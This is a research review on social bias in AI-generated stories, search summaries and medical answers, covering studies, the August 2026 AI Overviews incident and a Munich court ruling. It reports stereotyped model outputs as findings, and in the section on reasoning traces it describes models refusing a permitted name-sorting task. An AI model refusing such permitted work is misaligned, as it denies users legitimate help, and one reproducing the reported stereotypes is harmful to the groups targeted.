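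Some exaggeration can occur without any prompt. In *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models*, Perera and Patel (2023) trained denoising models that simply produce faces. When 57.5% of the training faces were white and the rest black, 66% of the model's output was white. Another model, trained on a set that was 55.3% women, produced 58% women. Some of the change must be drift, however, because models trained on equal numbers of men and women sometimes still produced more of one than the other, and an even split has no majority to exaggerate. Which group the models overproduced depended on the size of the training set.

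Researchers also use "amplification" when they compare a model's output with the real world instead of its training data. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) found that 99% of Stable Diffusion's pictures of software developers showed people whom a classifier labelled white, compared with 56% of software developers in the United States. The objection about captions therefore doesn't undermine this result, but the result also doesn't show that the model exaggerated its training data. Marin-Llobet and colleagues nevertheless cite it among their evidence that effects in model output are typically "exaggerated relative to the training data and the humans who produced it". Their evidence doesn't establish the part of that claim about training data.

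The objection also applies to text, because writers label the unexpected. Thaler and colleagues' counts include phrases such as "female engineer", which their prompts avoid. Those phrases make the training text look more balanced than its unlabelled sentences are, so the model's exaggeration looks larger. We don't know how much of the 10 points would remain after a correction, and we can't work it out from the figures for pictures. A good test would be to cut off training sentences just before the first gendered word and let the model continue. Models are trained to match the data in exactly that situation, so there is reason to expect the exaggeration to shrink.

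Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change the text a model generates. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) gave four models 4,442 requests such as "Choose a random number", 30 times each. One version of OLMo 3 answered 42 in 73% of its samples. When the researchers worked the same request into everyday situations, such as picking a raffle number, the share fell to 13%. Across the four models, only about a quarter of the strong preferences persisted after such rewording. Conclusions drawn from a single prompt may therefore be unreliable, although the preferences in this study are not social biases.

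Tuning narrowed the range of answers here too, but about half of the narrowing came from supervised fine-tuning, before preference tuning began. Vo and colleagues found that one answer dominated for 18% of the requests in the base version of OLMo 3. That share rose to 36% after supervised fine-tuning and 52% after the last stage.

The objection about prompts also concerns only the cause of the exaggeration. People who want a story about an engineer type a short request, not a sentence from the training data. If women are 10% of the engineers in the resulting stories but 25% of those in the training data, readers see 10% whether or not the model amplified anything in the technical sense. Campbell and colleagues' premise therefore fails for those readers.

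### Biases about invented groups

A model cannot have copied a bias about an invented group from its training data. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests for such biases with a game from psychology. The model plays a hiring consultant in a fictional city whose residents belong to four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, one member of each group applies for a job, and the model picks one of them and learns whether the hire succeeded. Every candidate has a 90% chance of success at every job, but the model isn't told this.

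The jobs fall into four classes, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. To measure how far a model sorted the groups into different classes, Wu and colleagues used a stratification index,

SI = log₂ 4 − average over groups of H(*p*_g),

where *p*_g is the distribution of group *g*'s hires over the four classes and H is its entropy in bits. The index is 0 if every group gets an equal mix of jobs, and 2 if each group gets only one class. Purely random hiring scores 0.25, because 40 rounds are too few for chance differences to even out.

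Human players scored 0.84, while the leading models of 2025 averaged 1.39 and OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83. Older and smaller models generally sorted the groups less, although they did worse on BBQ, a standard test of social bias made up of separate questions. Wu and colleagues also found the pattern when they had models settle refugees or assign conscripts, with average scores of 1.13 and 1.26.

Early successes probably keep the model from experimenting further. If a Tufa gets the first job as a doctor and does well, as nine in ten would, the model keeps hiring Tufa doctors and never learns that the Weki are just as good. The game does little to discourage this, since the model loses no points for it. When Wu and colleagues cut the chance of success to 10%, so that most first choices failed, GPT-4o hired almost at random. When they used more realistic chances, which differed by job, its score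 rose again, to 0.60 or 0.82 depending on whether the model reasoned before answering.

To check whether the invented names had associations of their own, Wu and colleagues measured how much each group's jobs changed between games, on a scale where 0 means no change. If a model associated the name "Tufa" with doctors, for example, it would make the Tufa doctors in every game. The models averaged 0.52, slightly above the human figure of 0.47, so in most cases the biases arose during play. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4 when it answered without reasoning first. It sorted the groups almost as strongly as o3, with an index of 1.79, but scored only 0.30 for change, so the names, or the order in which the groups appeared, may have contributed to its bias.

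Training data could still supply the habit of generalising from a few cases, which people share, but not the belief that the Weki make good janitors. Under the definition that Gallegos and colleagues use, that belief is not a social bias, because it does not stem from historical inequality. It could still harm a Weki who is turned away from every job as a doctor because of it.

This result may not extend far to ordinary writing, because a model that writes one story gets no feedback to overgeneralise from. It matters more for models that make a series of decisions and remember the outcomes. Groups of models can also develop biases together. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) found that models that settled on shared conventions by interacting developed strong collective preferences, even when the individual models had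 none. Those preferences were about conventions, not people.

### How much of the premise survives?

Copying has the best support. A model's stereotypes follow the word patterns in its training text, and new training text can give it new stereotypes. But it is too strong to say that models copy their data accurately. In the one large comparison of generated text with its source, the base model exaggerated the male majority, and the tuned versions departed from the data in a different direction. Some exaggeration is likely even with well-matched prompts, but the 10-point figure probably overestimates what the model itself adds. New bias is well established for repeated decisions with feedback, but not for single pieces of writing.

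There is even less evidence for minority groups. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI and found that 80% dealt with gender and 30% with race or ethnicity. Comparisons of generated text with training text also focus more on gender. Yahia and colleagues found that models follow their training text for most of the types of bias tested, but Thaler and colleagues measured exaggeration only for men and women. Few studies have measured whether a language model exaggerates or merely repeats what its training text contains about Muslims, Roma or disabled people.

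## What do current models write about minority groups?

For *StereoTales* (2026), Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues had 23 models write roughly 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt gave the main character one of 79 traits, such as being Jewish or having a high income, and placed the character in one of 36 situations, such as a job interview. Each model wrote one story per combination in each language. Three language models then read each story and recorded the main character's age, religion, occupation and other attributes.

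The researchers looked for traits that the models tended to combine, using a measure called lift:

Lift(*a*, *b*) = P(*b* | *a*) / P(*b*),

where *a* is the trait in the prompt and *b* is a trait the model added. If 2% of all main characters were Jewish but 5% of the wealthy ones were (invented figures), the lift would be 2.5. Le Jeune and colleagues kept the statistically significant combinations with a lift of at least 2, which left 1,580. They then recruited 247 people in the UK, about eight of whom rated each combination. It counted as harmful if the median rater agreed that it reinforces a harmful stereotype.

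Every model produced harmful combinations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, along with about 200 benign ones. All 23 models disproportionately gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts. Twelve disproportionately gave Jewish characters jobs in finance, and ten disproportionately made wealthy characters Jewish. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. A quarter of the harmful combinations appeared in at least half of the models, which suggests a common source, such as similar training text, but the study did not trace any of them to training data.

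Lift compares some of a model's stories with its other stories, not with the population, so a high lift doesn't show that a portrayal is inaccurate. A high lift is also much harder to reach for common traits. If half of all main characters are women, an occupation has a lift of 2 for women only if every character who has it is a woman. A trait found in 1% of all main characters reaches the same lift at 2%, so some of the harmful combinations may occur in few stories.

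About half of the harmful combinations that a model produced appeared in only one or two languages. In English, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated. They linked rural life with illiteracy almost exclusively in languages associated with developing countries, but linked poverty with disability in all ten languages. In each language, models generally produced more harmful combinations about groups that are protected minorities among its speakers. An audit in English alone would miss many harmful combinations. The raters probably missed some too, since all lived in the UK and 90% were white.

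*AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds* (Jeffay, 2026) describes a study of Jewish characters in ChatGPT's writing by the Israeli researchers Gal Gutman and Michael Gilead. They had ChatGPT list 126 typically Jewish names and 126 non-Jewish ones, and write a 100-word biography for each. After removing the names and all references to religion, they asked a different model to rate the people described. It rated the characters originally given Jewish names as more competent, privileged and dominant, but less warm and likeable.

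The stereotype was therefore in the descriptions themselves. But names like Gabriel Horowitz and Kyle White may suggest different social classes as well as different religions, which could explain part of the gap. The study came out in June 2026 but used GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, along with DeepSeek and Mistral, so StereoTales is better evidence that newer models still link Jews with money.

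### Why standard tests miss this

Laboratories often release a new model with a system card that describes its abilities and risks. According to Le Jeune and colleagues, the March 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a score of 99.7% on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. They add that GPT-5.4 also scores near the maximum on such tests.

Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, explain how BBQ works. A question might describe two people of different races who go to a restaurant that then blows up, and ask who did it. If the text contains no evidence, the right answer is that there is not enough information. The bias score for such questions is

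(1 − accuracy) × (2*b* − 1),

where *b* is the share of stereotypical answers among those that name someone. If the 99.7% applies to these questions, the score cannot exceed 0.003, even if every mistake follows a stereotype.

That is an achievement, but it shows only that the model avoids unsupported guesses when asked to choose an answer. BBQ doesn't include any stories. A single story about a Jewish banker has no answer to mark wrong, and the stereotype becomes visible only when someone compares many stories.

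Asking models to check their own stories would help only partly. Le Jeune and colleagues had the 23 models rate the same combinations as the human raters, and the average ratings correlated at 0.62. The models rated stereotypes about gender as slightly more harmful than people did, but underrated those about religion, immigration status, age, education and income. The gaps were small, at most 0.31 points on a five-point scale, but education and income were also among the attributes with the most harmful combinations.

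### Stories where the prompt names no group

People who ask a model for a story often don't specify anyone's race or gender. In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) studied what models write in that case. In 2023 they gave five leading models (ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2) 100 prompts about school, work and personal relationships in the United States, and collected 1,000 responses to each prompt from each model. Half of the prompts were neutral, and half included a powerful and a less powerful character, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one.

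Most of the characters had only first names, so the researchers estimated race from the records of 27 million Florida voters. About 75% of the voters called Sarah were white, for instance, so each Sarah counted as 0.75 of a white character. The researchers used Wikipedia for Middle Eastern and Pacific Islander names, which the voter records don't separate.

They called the first harm *omission* and measured it in the neutral stories with a representation ratio,

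R_rep = p(group) / p*(group),

where p is a group's share of the characters and p* is its share of the US population, mostly according to the census. A ratio of 1 means that the two match. In PaLM 2's stories about relationships, 84.1% of the characters were white, compared with 59.3% of the population, for a ratio of about 1.4. The median ratios for racial minorities ranged from 0.22 to 0.66. Non-binary characters had a median ratio of 0.10.

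*Subordination* means that a group appears more often in the weaker role. Shieh and colleagues divided a group's share of the weaker characters by its share of the powerful ones, so a ratio above 1 indicates subordination. Their counts of common names in the school stories show the pattern clearly:

| Name | Neutral story | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
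| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 0 | 134 |
| Amari | 176 | 1,251 | 2 |

The models wrote 75,000 stories about a star student and a struggling one, and they named the struggling student Maria in about 18% of them. Only PaLM 2 used the name Amari, which belongs mostly to Black people.

In a later summary, Shieh and colleagues report that Claude cast Juan as a struggling student 1,380 times and as a star once. The exact size of such a large ratio means little, because casting Juan as a star one more time would have halved it. The direction is much better established, since the models subordinated minority names in 104 of 120 combinations of race, gender, topic and model, and white names in 1 of 30.

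To study *stereotyping*, the researchers read samples of the stories. In one by Claude 2.0, John is the star of his Spanish class and tutors Maria, who has just moved from Mexico and struggles with Spanish, her native language. Many Asian, Latino and Middle Eastern characters were also foreigners who needed help adjusting.

The wording of the prompts may have encouraged this. In the published examples, "American" describes the powerful character, as in "an American star student who mentors a struggling student". A model could take this to imply that the other student is not American. That would explain why some of the other characters were immigrants, but not why the American character was so rarely named Juan.

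These five models are obsolete. StereoTales examined only main characters, so it doesn't show whether newer models still cast minorities in the weaker role. It did find a link between Latin American immigrants and low education, which resembles Maria's story. But the pattern may have reversed for women in high-status jobs, since most of the chief executives invented by the six models in Zheng and colleagues' study were women.

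### Overt and covert bias

Overt bias is what a model expresses when asked about a group directly, while covert bias appears only in indirect tests. Tuning seems to reduce overt bias. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* tested 77 models with sentence openings such as "We are" and found clear favouritism towards the speaker's own group, and hostility to others, in nearly all base models but only some tuned ones.

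Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, tested for covert racism without mentioning race. They gave 12 models texts in African American English or standard American English, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy", and measured which adjectives the models associated with each speaker. In one version of the test, the paired texts had the same meaning, so only the dialect could explain a difference in the adjectives.

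When asked about African Americans directly, GPT-4's top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For speakers of African American English, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". In hypothetical decisions, the models gave these speakers less prestigious jobs and more often convicted them and sentenced them to death. Further tests suggested that a general bias against dialects or non-standard grammar could not explain the results. Training on human feedback widened the gap between overt and covert stereotypes.

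Hofmann and colleagues call the covert stereotypes more negative than any recorded in experiments on people, including Americans in 1933. But the people in those experiments judged African Americans as a named group, while the models judged speakers of a dialect. Other experiments show that people also judge a Black speaker more harshly for using the dialect, so a fair comparison would give people and models the same texts. Comparing GPT-4's two lists with each other avoids this problem.

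*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that models that seemed unbiased on standard tests showed consistent bias on 15 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The study adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words as fast as they can and tend to be slower when the categories go against a stereotype. Psychologists disagree about whether the human test measures personal prejudice or only associations people have picked up from their surroundings. In the version for models, a prompt lists words such as "salary" and "wedding" and asks the model to write "Ben" or "Julia" next to each one. The score measures how consistently the model's choices follow the stereotype.

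Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the test on those 15 stereotypes with newer models to see whether writing out reasoning before answering reduces implicit bias.

| Models | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
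| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

A score of *s* means the average share of stereotypical choices is (1 + *s*)/2, so reasoning reduced Claude's share from 79% to 59%. The OpenAI result is harder to interpret because it compares two different models.

Reasoning did not produce a similar reduction for neutral words that often appear near bad things, such as "cause". It also had almost no effect on the skin tone test, perhaps because "dark" and "light" have many other meanings. So reasoning probably doesn't weaken learned associations in general. It seems to help some models detect that a task involves a social stereotype, and their safety training can then affect the answer.

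### Do longer reasoning traces indicate bias?

Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, measured the length of models' reasoning rather than their answers. They told five models to sort names under a rule that paired men with career and women with family, and under another that did the reverse. In the paper's illustration, a model uses 64 tokens of reasoning to sort "Steve" under the stereotypical rule and 192 under the other.

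Four of the models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B) generally wrote more when the rule went against a stereotype. For o3-mini, the difference averaged 53% across the ten tests. On race and gender, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead wrote about 47 to 67 more tokens when the rule followed the stereotype.

Lee and Lai treat token counts as analogous to human reaction times, but the counts are weak evidence of social bias. All five models also wrote more when they had to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. Token counts therefore rise with unfamiliar combinations in general, including ones that don't involve prejudice. The models also had to follow a rule that determined the answer, so extra tokens don't mean that a user would get a more biased one.

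Claude's result is especially hard to interpret, and Lee and Lai leave its cause open. Its reasoning often discussed bias and sometimes named the Implicit Association Test, so the extra tokens may reflect caution about stereotypes rather than a reversed prejudice. But it mentioned the test more often under the rule that went against the stereotype, which doesn't fit that explanation well.

Even the content of a model's reasoning is an unreliable guide to its answer. Rajwal and colleagues scored the reasoning and answers of five models for bias and found correlations below 0.6 between the two. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes research in which removing half of the reasoning steps barely affected performance. But the steps do have some influence, since all five models gave less biased answers when Rajwal and colleagues inserted unbiased reasoning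 into the prompt.

The refusals in Lee and Lai's experiment are more informative because users would see them. Nearly all the refusals concerned race. Claude refused 21% of the requests, mostly when the rule followed the stereotype. OpenAI's o3-mini refused 6%, and 85% of those refusals came when the rule contradicted the stereotype, so a safeguard like that could protect a stereotype.

### Medical and care records

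Unlike a short story, an answer to a medical question is presented as fact. *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester et al., 2023) tested ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard and Claude on nine questions about race and medicine, asking each question five times. Physicians who checked the answers found discredited claims from every model.

All four models described nonexistent differences in skin thickness between Black and white people. When asked how to estimate kidney function, ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes recommended adjusting for race, even when the question didn't mention race. They sometimes justified this with false claims about Black people's muscle mass. The models did better on well-known myths, and all of them correctly denied that white people have larger brains.

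Wrong answers often appeared in only some of the five runs, so two doctors could ask the same question and get different advice. A small test can also miss such errors, because a model that gives a false answer 20% of the time will give none in about a third of five-run tests (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

Later studies have focused more on invented patients. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* had GPT-4 and GPT-4o each write 15,000 cases covering 15 heart conditions. The study found GPT-4 overrepresented men in 14 conditions, by an average of 30%, compared with US patients. A doctor who trains on such cases might be slower to suspect heart disease in a woman. According to HospiMedica International's *Study Reveals Persistent Race and Gender Bias in Medical AI Models* (2026), researchers at Flinders University found that two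 reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, still reproduced racial and gender stereotypes in common medical scenarios.

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested language models on summarising case notes, a task some care services already give them. Rickman took records of 617 older people from a London local authority and made a second version of each with the gender swapped. Four models summarised both versions. Since the two versions described identical needs, any consistent difference between the summaries came from the model.

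Rickman compared models' summaries of care records with their summaries of the same records with the person's gender swapped. Llama 3 showed no significant differences. Google's Gemma wrote more about men's physical and mental health and described their conditions more directly, while it more often downplayed women's needs. Its summaries of men were also more negative in tone, which may help men get care, because services allocate it by need. A simple sentiment score would instead suggest bias against men. A possible weakness of the study is that Llama 3 also produced the gender-swapped records, although Rickman discarded pairs whose sentences didn't match in length.

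Llama 3 and Gemma differed even though both came out in 2024 and did the same job, so a care service could avoid this bias by testing models before choosing one. But Rickman didn't study whether social workers who read Gemma's summaries would offer women less care.

### From thousands of samples to one reader

The story audits also did not test how the stories affect readers. The raters in StereoTales judged pairs of traits and never saw the stories. Shieh and colleagues infer psychological harm from earlier experiments in which reminders of a stereotype impaired people's performance, but they did not show their generated stories to readers.

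Readers also see far fewer samples than researchers do. In the invented example above, 5% of wealthy characters were Jewish, compared with 2% of all characters. Someone who read ten stories about wealthy people would have a 40% chance of seeing at least one Jewish character, compared with 18% at the overall rate, and could hardly detect the pattern. By contrast, a teacher who used the 2023 models to generate a dozen stories about a star student and a struggling one would have had about a 90% chance of getting at least one struggling student named Maria.

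Audits use prompts and settings chosen to reveal patterns, not to match what people ask for. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026), which collected about 350,000 stories from three open models, used a relatively high temperature to encourage variety, so ordinary users may get more uniform stories. Neither StereoTales nor *Laissez-Faire Harms* gave its prompts to human writers, so they don't show whether generated stories contain more stereotypes than the stories people would otherwise read.

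## Do readers take generated text for neutral fact, and why?

Campbell and colleagues' warning applies only if readers take generated text for objective truth. They might believe a false claim, such as that Black people have thicker skin than white people, or they might overlook a slant. A story about a struggling student named Maria contains no claim that anyone could check, but readers can still take it for a neutral picture of a classroom. Experiments on trust often use questions with right and wrong answers, so they reveal more about whether readers believe false claims than about whether they notice slant.

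### What makes generated text look authoritative

A chatbot's answer has no visible author, so a reader can't ask who wrote it and what that person wants, as they could with a newspaper column that has a byline or a forum post that has a username. The prose is also usually fluent and steady in tone, even when the model gave that answer only slightly more probability than the alternatives.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people language models' answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions, along with the models' explanations. They asked participants how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

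A common measure of this kind of mismatch is the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) · |acc_m − conf_m|.

To compute the error, researchers sort N answers into groups by how confident readers were in them. Group *m* contains n_m answers, conf_m is the readers' average confidence in those answers, and acc_m is the share that are correct. In an invented example, readers are 90% confident in half of the answers and 70% confident in the rest, but only 70% of the first half and 60% of the second are correct. The error is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 percentage points.

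The models' probabilities were a better guide to accuracy than the readers' judgments. When Steyvers and colleagues adjusted the explanations to match those probabilities, readers became better at judging whether the answers were correct. The default explanations left out information about uncertainty that the probabilities contained. But this method requires a correct answer for comparison, and there is none when a model chooses the gender of an invented engineer.

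A short phrase can affect how much readers trust generated text. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, a 2024 experiment, Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", participants had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Perhaps the first person reminds readers that the answer comes from a source that can be wrong.

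A traditional page of search results lists several websites, which may disagree with each other. An AI summary merges them into one answer. The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of their visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits. The summaries may not have caused the whole gap, since Google shows them more for some kinds of search than for others. But the 1% figure suggests that readers rarely compare a summary with its sources.

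Readers who see a single answer also can't tell how much a model's answers vary. In *One vs. Many*, another experiment from 2024, Lee, Son and colleagues gave 252 people one or more generated passages that answered the same question. When the passages contradicted each other, participants thought less of the AI's abilities but understood the information better. Most chatbots and search engines show one passage, so their readers don't see such contradictions. More samples would not help if a model makes the engineer a man every time. Someone who reads three of its stories will find no contradiction, and the agreement might even make the pattern look more like a fact.

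Readers may also imagine an author when none is visible. A 2026 study in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* found that people tended to see AI as White, and linked this perception to greater trust in its advice. If perceived race causes some of that trust, readers may be giving generated text the credibility they give a member of the dominant group, and the text wouldn't seem neutral only because it has no author. But the link alone doesn't show that perceived race causes trust. People who already consider AI competent might picture it as White because they associate competence with White people.

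### The AI Overviews case of August 2026

Google places AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above the links on its results page, so people who never open a chatbot still see them. This includes children, because Google Search has no AI-specific age limit, according to *Google Search*, a risk assessment by the American non-profit Common Sense Media.

In August 2026, a Reddit user noticed that the overviews for searches beginning "I'm alone with" depended heavily on who was named. Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist “Advice” About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, confirmed this on 20 August. When they typed "I'm alone with an African", they got advice to lock the door and call emergency services if they felt unsafe. After a caveat that being alone with someone is a concern only for a person who feels threatened, the overview returned to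 suggestions such as leaving the area. A search about an Indian produced a similar warning. According to Drecksler (2026), in *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews*, the same search about a Briton produced advice to offer tea and remark on the weather.

Religion had a similar effect. In *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*, Mitra (2026), a search engine researcher, described getting a warning for "muslim" but not for "christian" or "hindu", and noted that other people had seen warnings for other religions. Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim* contrasts the warning about Muslims with an overview that described an Israeli as "an individual, just like anyone else".

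The story spread in France after 23 August, when the comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a comparison on Instagram. *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (Hajdari, 2026) recounts that a search about an Italian returned a response about charm and animated conversation, while the response about an Algerian included police numbers and a question about whether the user felt in danger. Some searches did not follow this pattern. The overview for a Haitian contained only a statement that nationality made no difference.

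The Italian fact-checking site Facta ran the most systematic check. It tested about 45 nationalities on 26 and 27 August, after Google had started making changes (Capoccia, 2026, *L’IA di Google ha un problema di pregiudizi razziali*). Five nationalities produced the same warning, which gave the numbers for the emergency services and for a helpline against violence and stalking. The table combines these tests with the earlier reports.

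| Language of the search | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| English | African, Indian, Pakistani, Muslim, Christian (some users) | Briton, Israeli, Hindu, Christian (other users) |
| French | Algerian, Arab | Italian, French |
| Italian | Moroccan, Algerian, Nigerian, Palestinian, Albanian, Christian, white person | German, Norwegian, Indian, Chinese, Israeli, Muslim, Black person |

Facta's searches were written from the point of view of a woman alone with a man. When its journalists reversed the roles, only the search about an Albanian woman returned a warning. So the overviews also reflected an assumption about which sex is dangerous, but that assumption can't explain why the answers differed between Moroccan and German men.

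Google replied on X on 20 August that the results "aren't what they should be" and that it was working on improvements. It said that results vary a lot between searches and that the inconsistent warnings were not limited to one group. According to Drecksler, Google also told Futurism, Tangermann and Christian's publication, that the word "alone" had triggered a safety flag.

Both of Google's explanations are plausible, but they don't rule out bias. Christians, white people and people from the American city of Virginia Beach also got warnings in some tests, but a warning that sometimes appears for every group can still appear much more often for some. The word "alone" may explain why the overviews contained warnings, but it was in all of these searches, so it doesn't explain why Algerians got one and Italians didn't.

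Chance could explain part of the difference. Mitra suspects that results depended on the user, the place and the time, and that Google may draw its answers at random from the model's probabilities. A screenshot shows only one draw, and the Italian results are hard to interpret without the rate of warnings for each group. Albanians and Moroccans are among Italy's largest immigrant groups, which suggests a stereotype about immigrants, but that wouldn't explain the warnings about Christians and white people. Google may have started by correcting the answers that drew the most complaints, which would leave "Christian" with a warning after "Muslim" had lost it.

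The changes came quickly but were incomplete. Drecksler notes that searches about nationalities turned neutral after Futurism contacted Google, though "Virginia Beach" still drew a warning. Hajdari reports that by 26 August, HuffPost journalists who repeated their searches got generic answers or requests for more context. The overview for "Muslim" eventually described being alone with a Muslim as completely normal and safe. But Facta's five warnings date from the same week. On 2 October, Life.ru's *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (2026) reported that Russian searches again gave different advice for different groups. For a Belarusian, the overview suggested ways to have a good time. For an Avar, a member of an ethnic group from the Caucasus, it suggested assessing the threat and finding a crowded place. Life.ru receives money from the Russian government, which has disputes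 with Google, so this report needs independent confirmation.

Saliou (2026), in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude*, extended the test from search to three chatbots. All three responded more favourably to Western nationalities than to several African ones, and all three flagged Roma as dangerous. Gemini responded directly to the bare statement, while ChatGPT and Claude gave a comparable answer only when asked a question.

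The people who exposed the warnings didn't take them for neutral fact. They noticed the problem because they changed one word and compared the results. Someone who searched once would have seen a single safety tip. The tip wasn't false, since anyone who feels in danger should call for help, but it could mislead by implication. If people expect others to say only as much as necessary, as Grice proposed, they will assume that a warning about an Algerian is there for a reason. The screenshots don't show whether ordinary searchers drew that conclusion, and probably few people type this phrase except to test it.

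### Whose statement is an overview?

How much a reader should trust an AI overview depends partly on who takes responsibility for it. Google has sometimes attributed an overview's content to its sources. In July 2026, users complained that the overview for "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" differed from the one for the same question about a Black doctor. Google replied that the response seemed to be "picking up particular web pages", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026). On this view, an overview mostly passes on what others have written.

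A Munich court rejected that view in LG München I (2026), a judgment dated 28 May. Two publishing companies had sued over the AI overview Google showed when users searched for the name of their online shop with the German word for "scam", a combination that Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and other dubious practices, but it had mixed the publishers up with unrelated companies.

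The court held that the overview was Google's own statement. Unlike a list of links, which helps people find what others have written, the overview summarised and evaluated the results in its own words, under its own headings, and advised readers what to do. It also contained claims that appeared on none of the linked websites, and one of its main sources didn't mention the publishers. The court reasoned that only Google controls the algorithms and that it can compare an overview with the pages behind it. If Google were not responsible, the publishers might have no one to sue, because no other website had made the false connection.

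Google objected that readers can check the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that users usually have no reason to check an overview, because it is a complete statement that makes sense by itself and contains no hint that it may be unreliable. It added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to verify every answer. The ruling supports the condition in Campbell and colleagues' warning, but it is a legal judgment about what a reasonable reader would do and does not measure what readers actually do.

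Google has said it will inform people in its AI Overviews when it's important to seek expert advice or verify the information. However, Gregory reported in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that the company plays down warnings that its medical advice may be wrong.

The Munich ruling would probably not help the groups in the August searches. The publishers could sue because the overviews named or clearly identified them, whereas "an Algerian" could be any of tens of millions of people. Under the German law the court applied, people must generally tolerate true statements of fact, even damaging ones. Opinions get more protection, because they can't be true or false. The court did ban one opinion, that the publishers were known for dubious practices, but largely because it rested on a false connection to other companies. Advice to call the police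 if you feel unsafe contains no such false fact. The groups might be able to use laws against discrimination instead, but the court did not base its decision on them.

The ruling is also not final. The court issued an interim injunction, granted most of what the publishers had asked for, and ordered Google to pay 80% of the court costs. Connor (2026) reports in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that Google plans to appeal.

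### Evidence that readers are more sceptical

If readers gave AI special authority, they should agree more with a statement when they think AI wrote it. Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content through Human Assessment*, tested this with 122 Spanish speakers. Participants rated 40 statements about men and women from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Half were biased statements from Google's autocomplete, such as "Men suppress their feelings". People wrote the other half, which described well-established facts, such as that women tend to hold fewer positions of power. In one round, the researchers told participants nothing about the source. In the other, they said that AI had generated some of the statements, but not which ones.

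| Median agreement | No information about the source | Told that some statements came from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Biased statements from autocomplete | 3 | 3 |
| Factual statements written by people | 4 | 5 |

Mentioning AI made no difference to agreement with the biased statements. Agreement with the factual ones rose, but the increase was not statistically significant. Participants took about 0.3 seconds longer over the factual statements when they knew that AI might have written them, though this effect was significant only in the group told in the second round.

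Participants agreed less with the biased statements than with the factual ones, so they did not accept everything they read. But the median response was 3, which is neutral, and many participants neither accepted nor rejected the stereotypes.

Serrano and colleagues suggest that people may scrutinise AI content less than human writing. Their results don't show this, because the researchers never told participants that a person had written a particular statement. Participants who distrusted AI also couldn't rate its statements lower, because they didn't know which ones it had written. The experiment is better evidence against a simple boost from the word "AI" than for trust or distrust in general.

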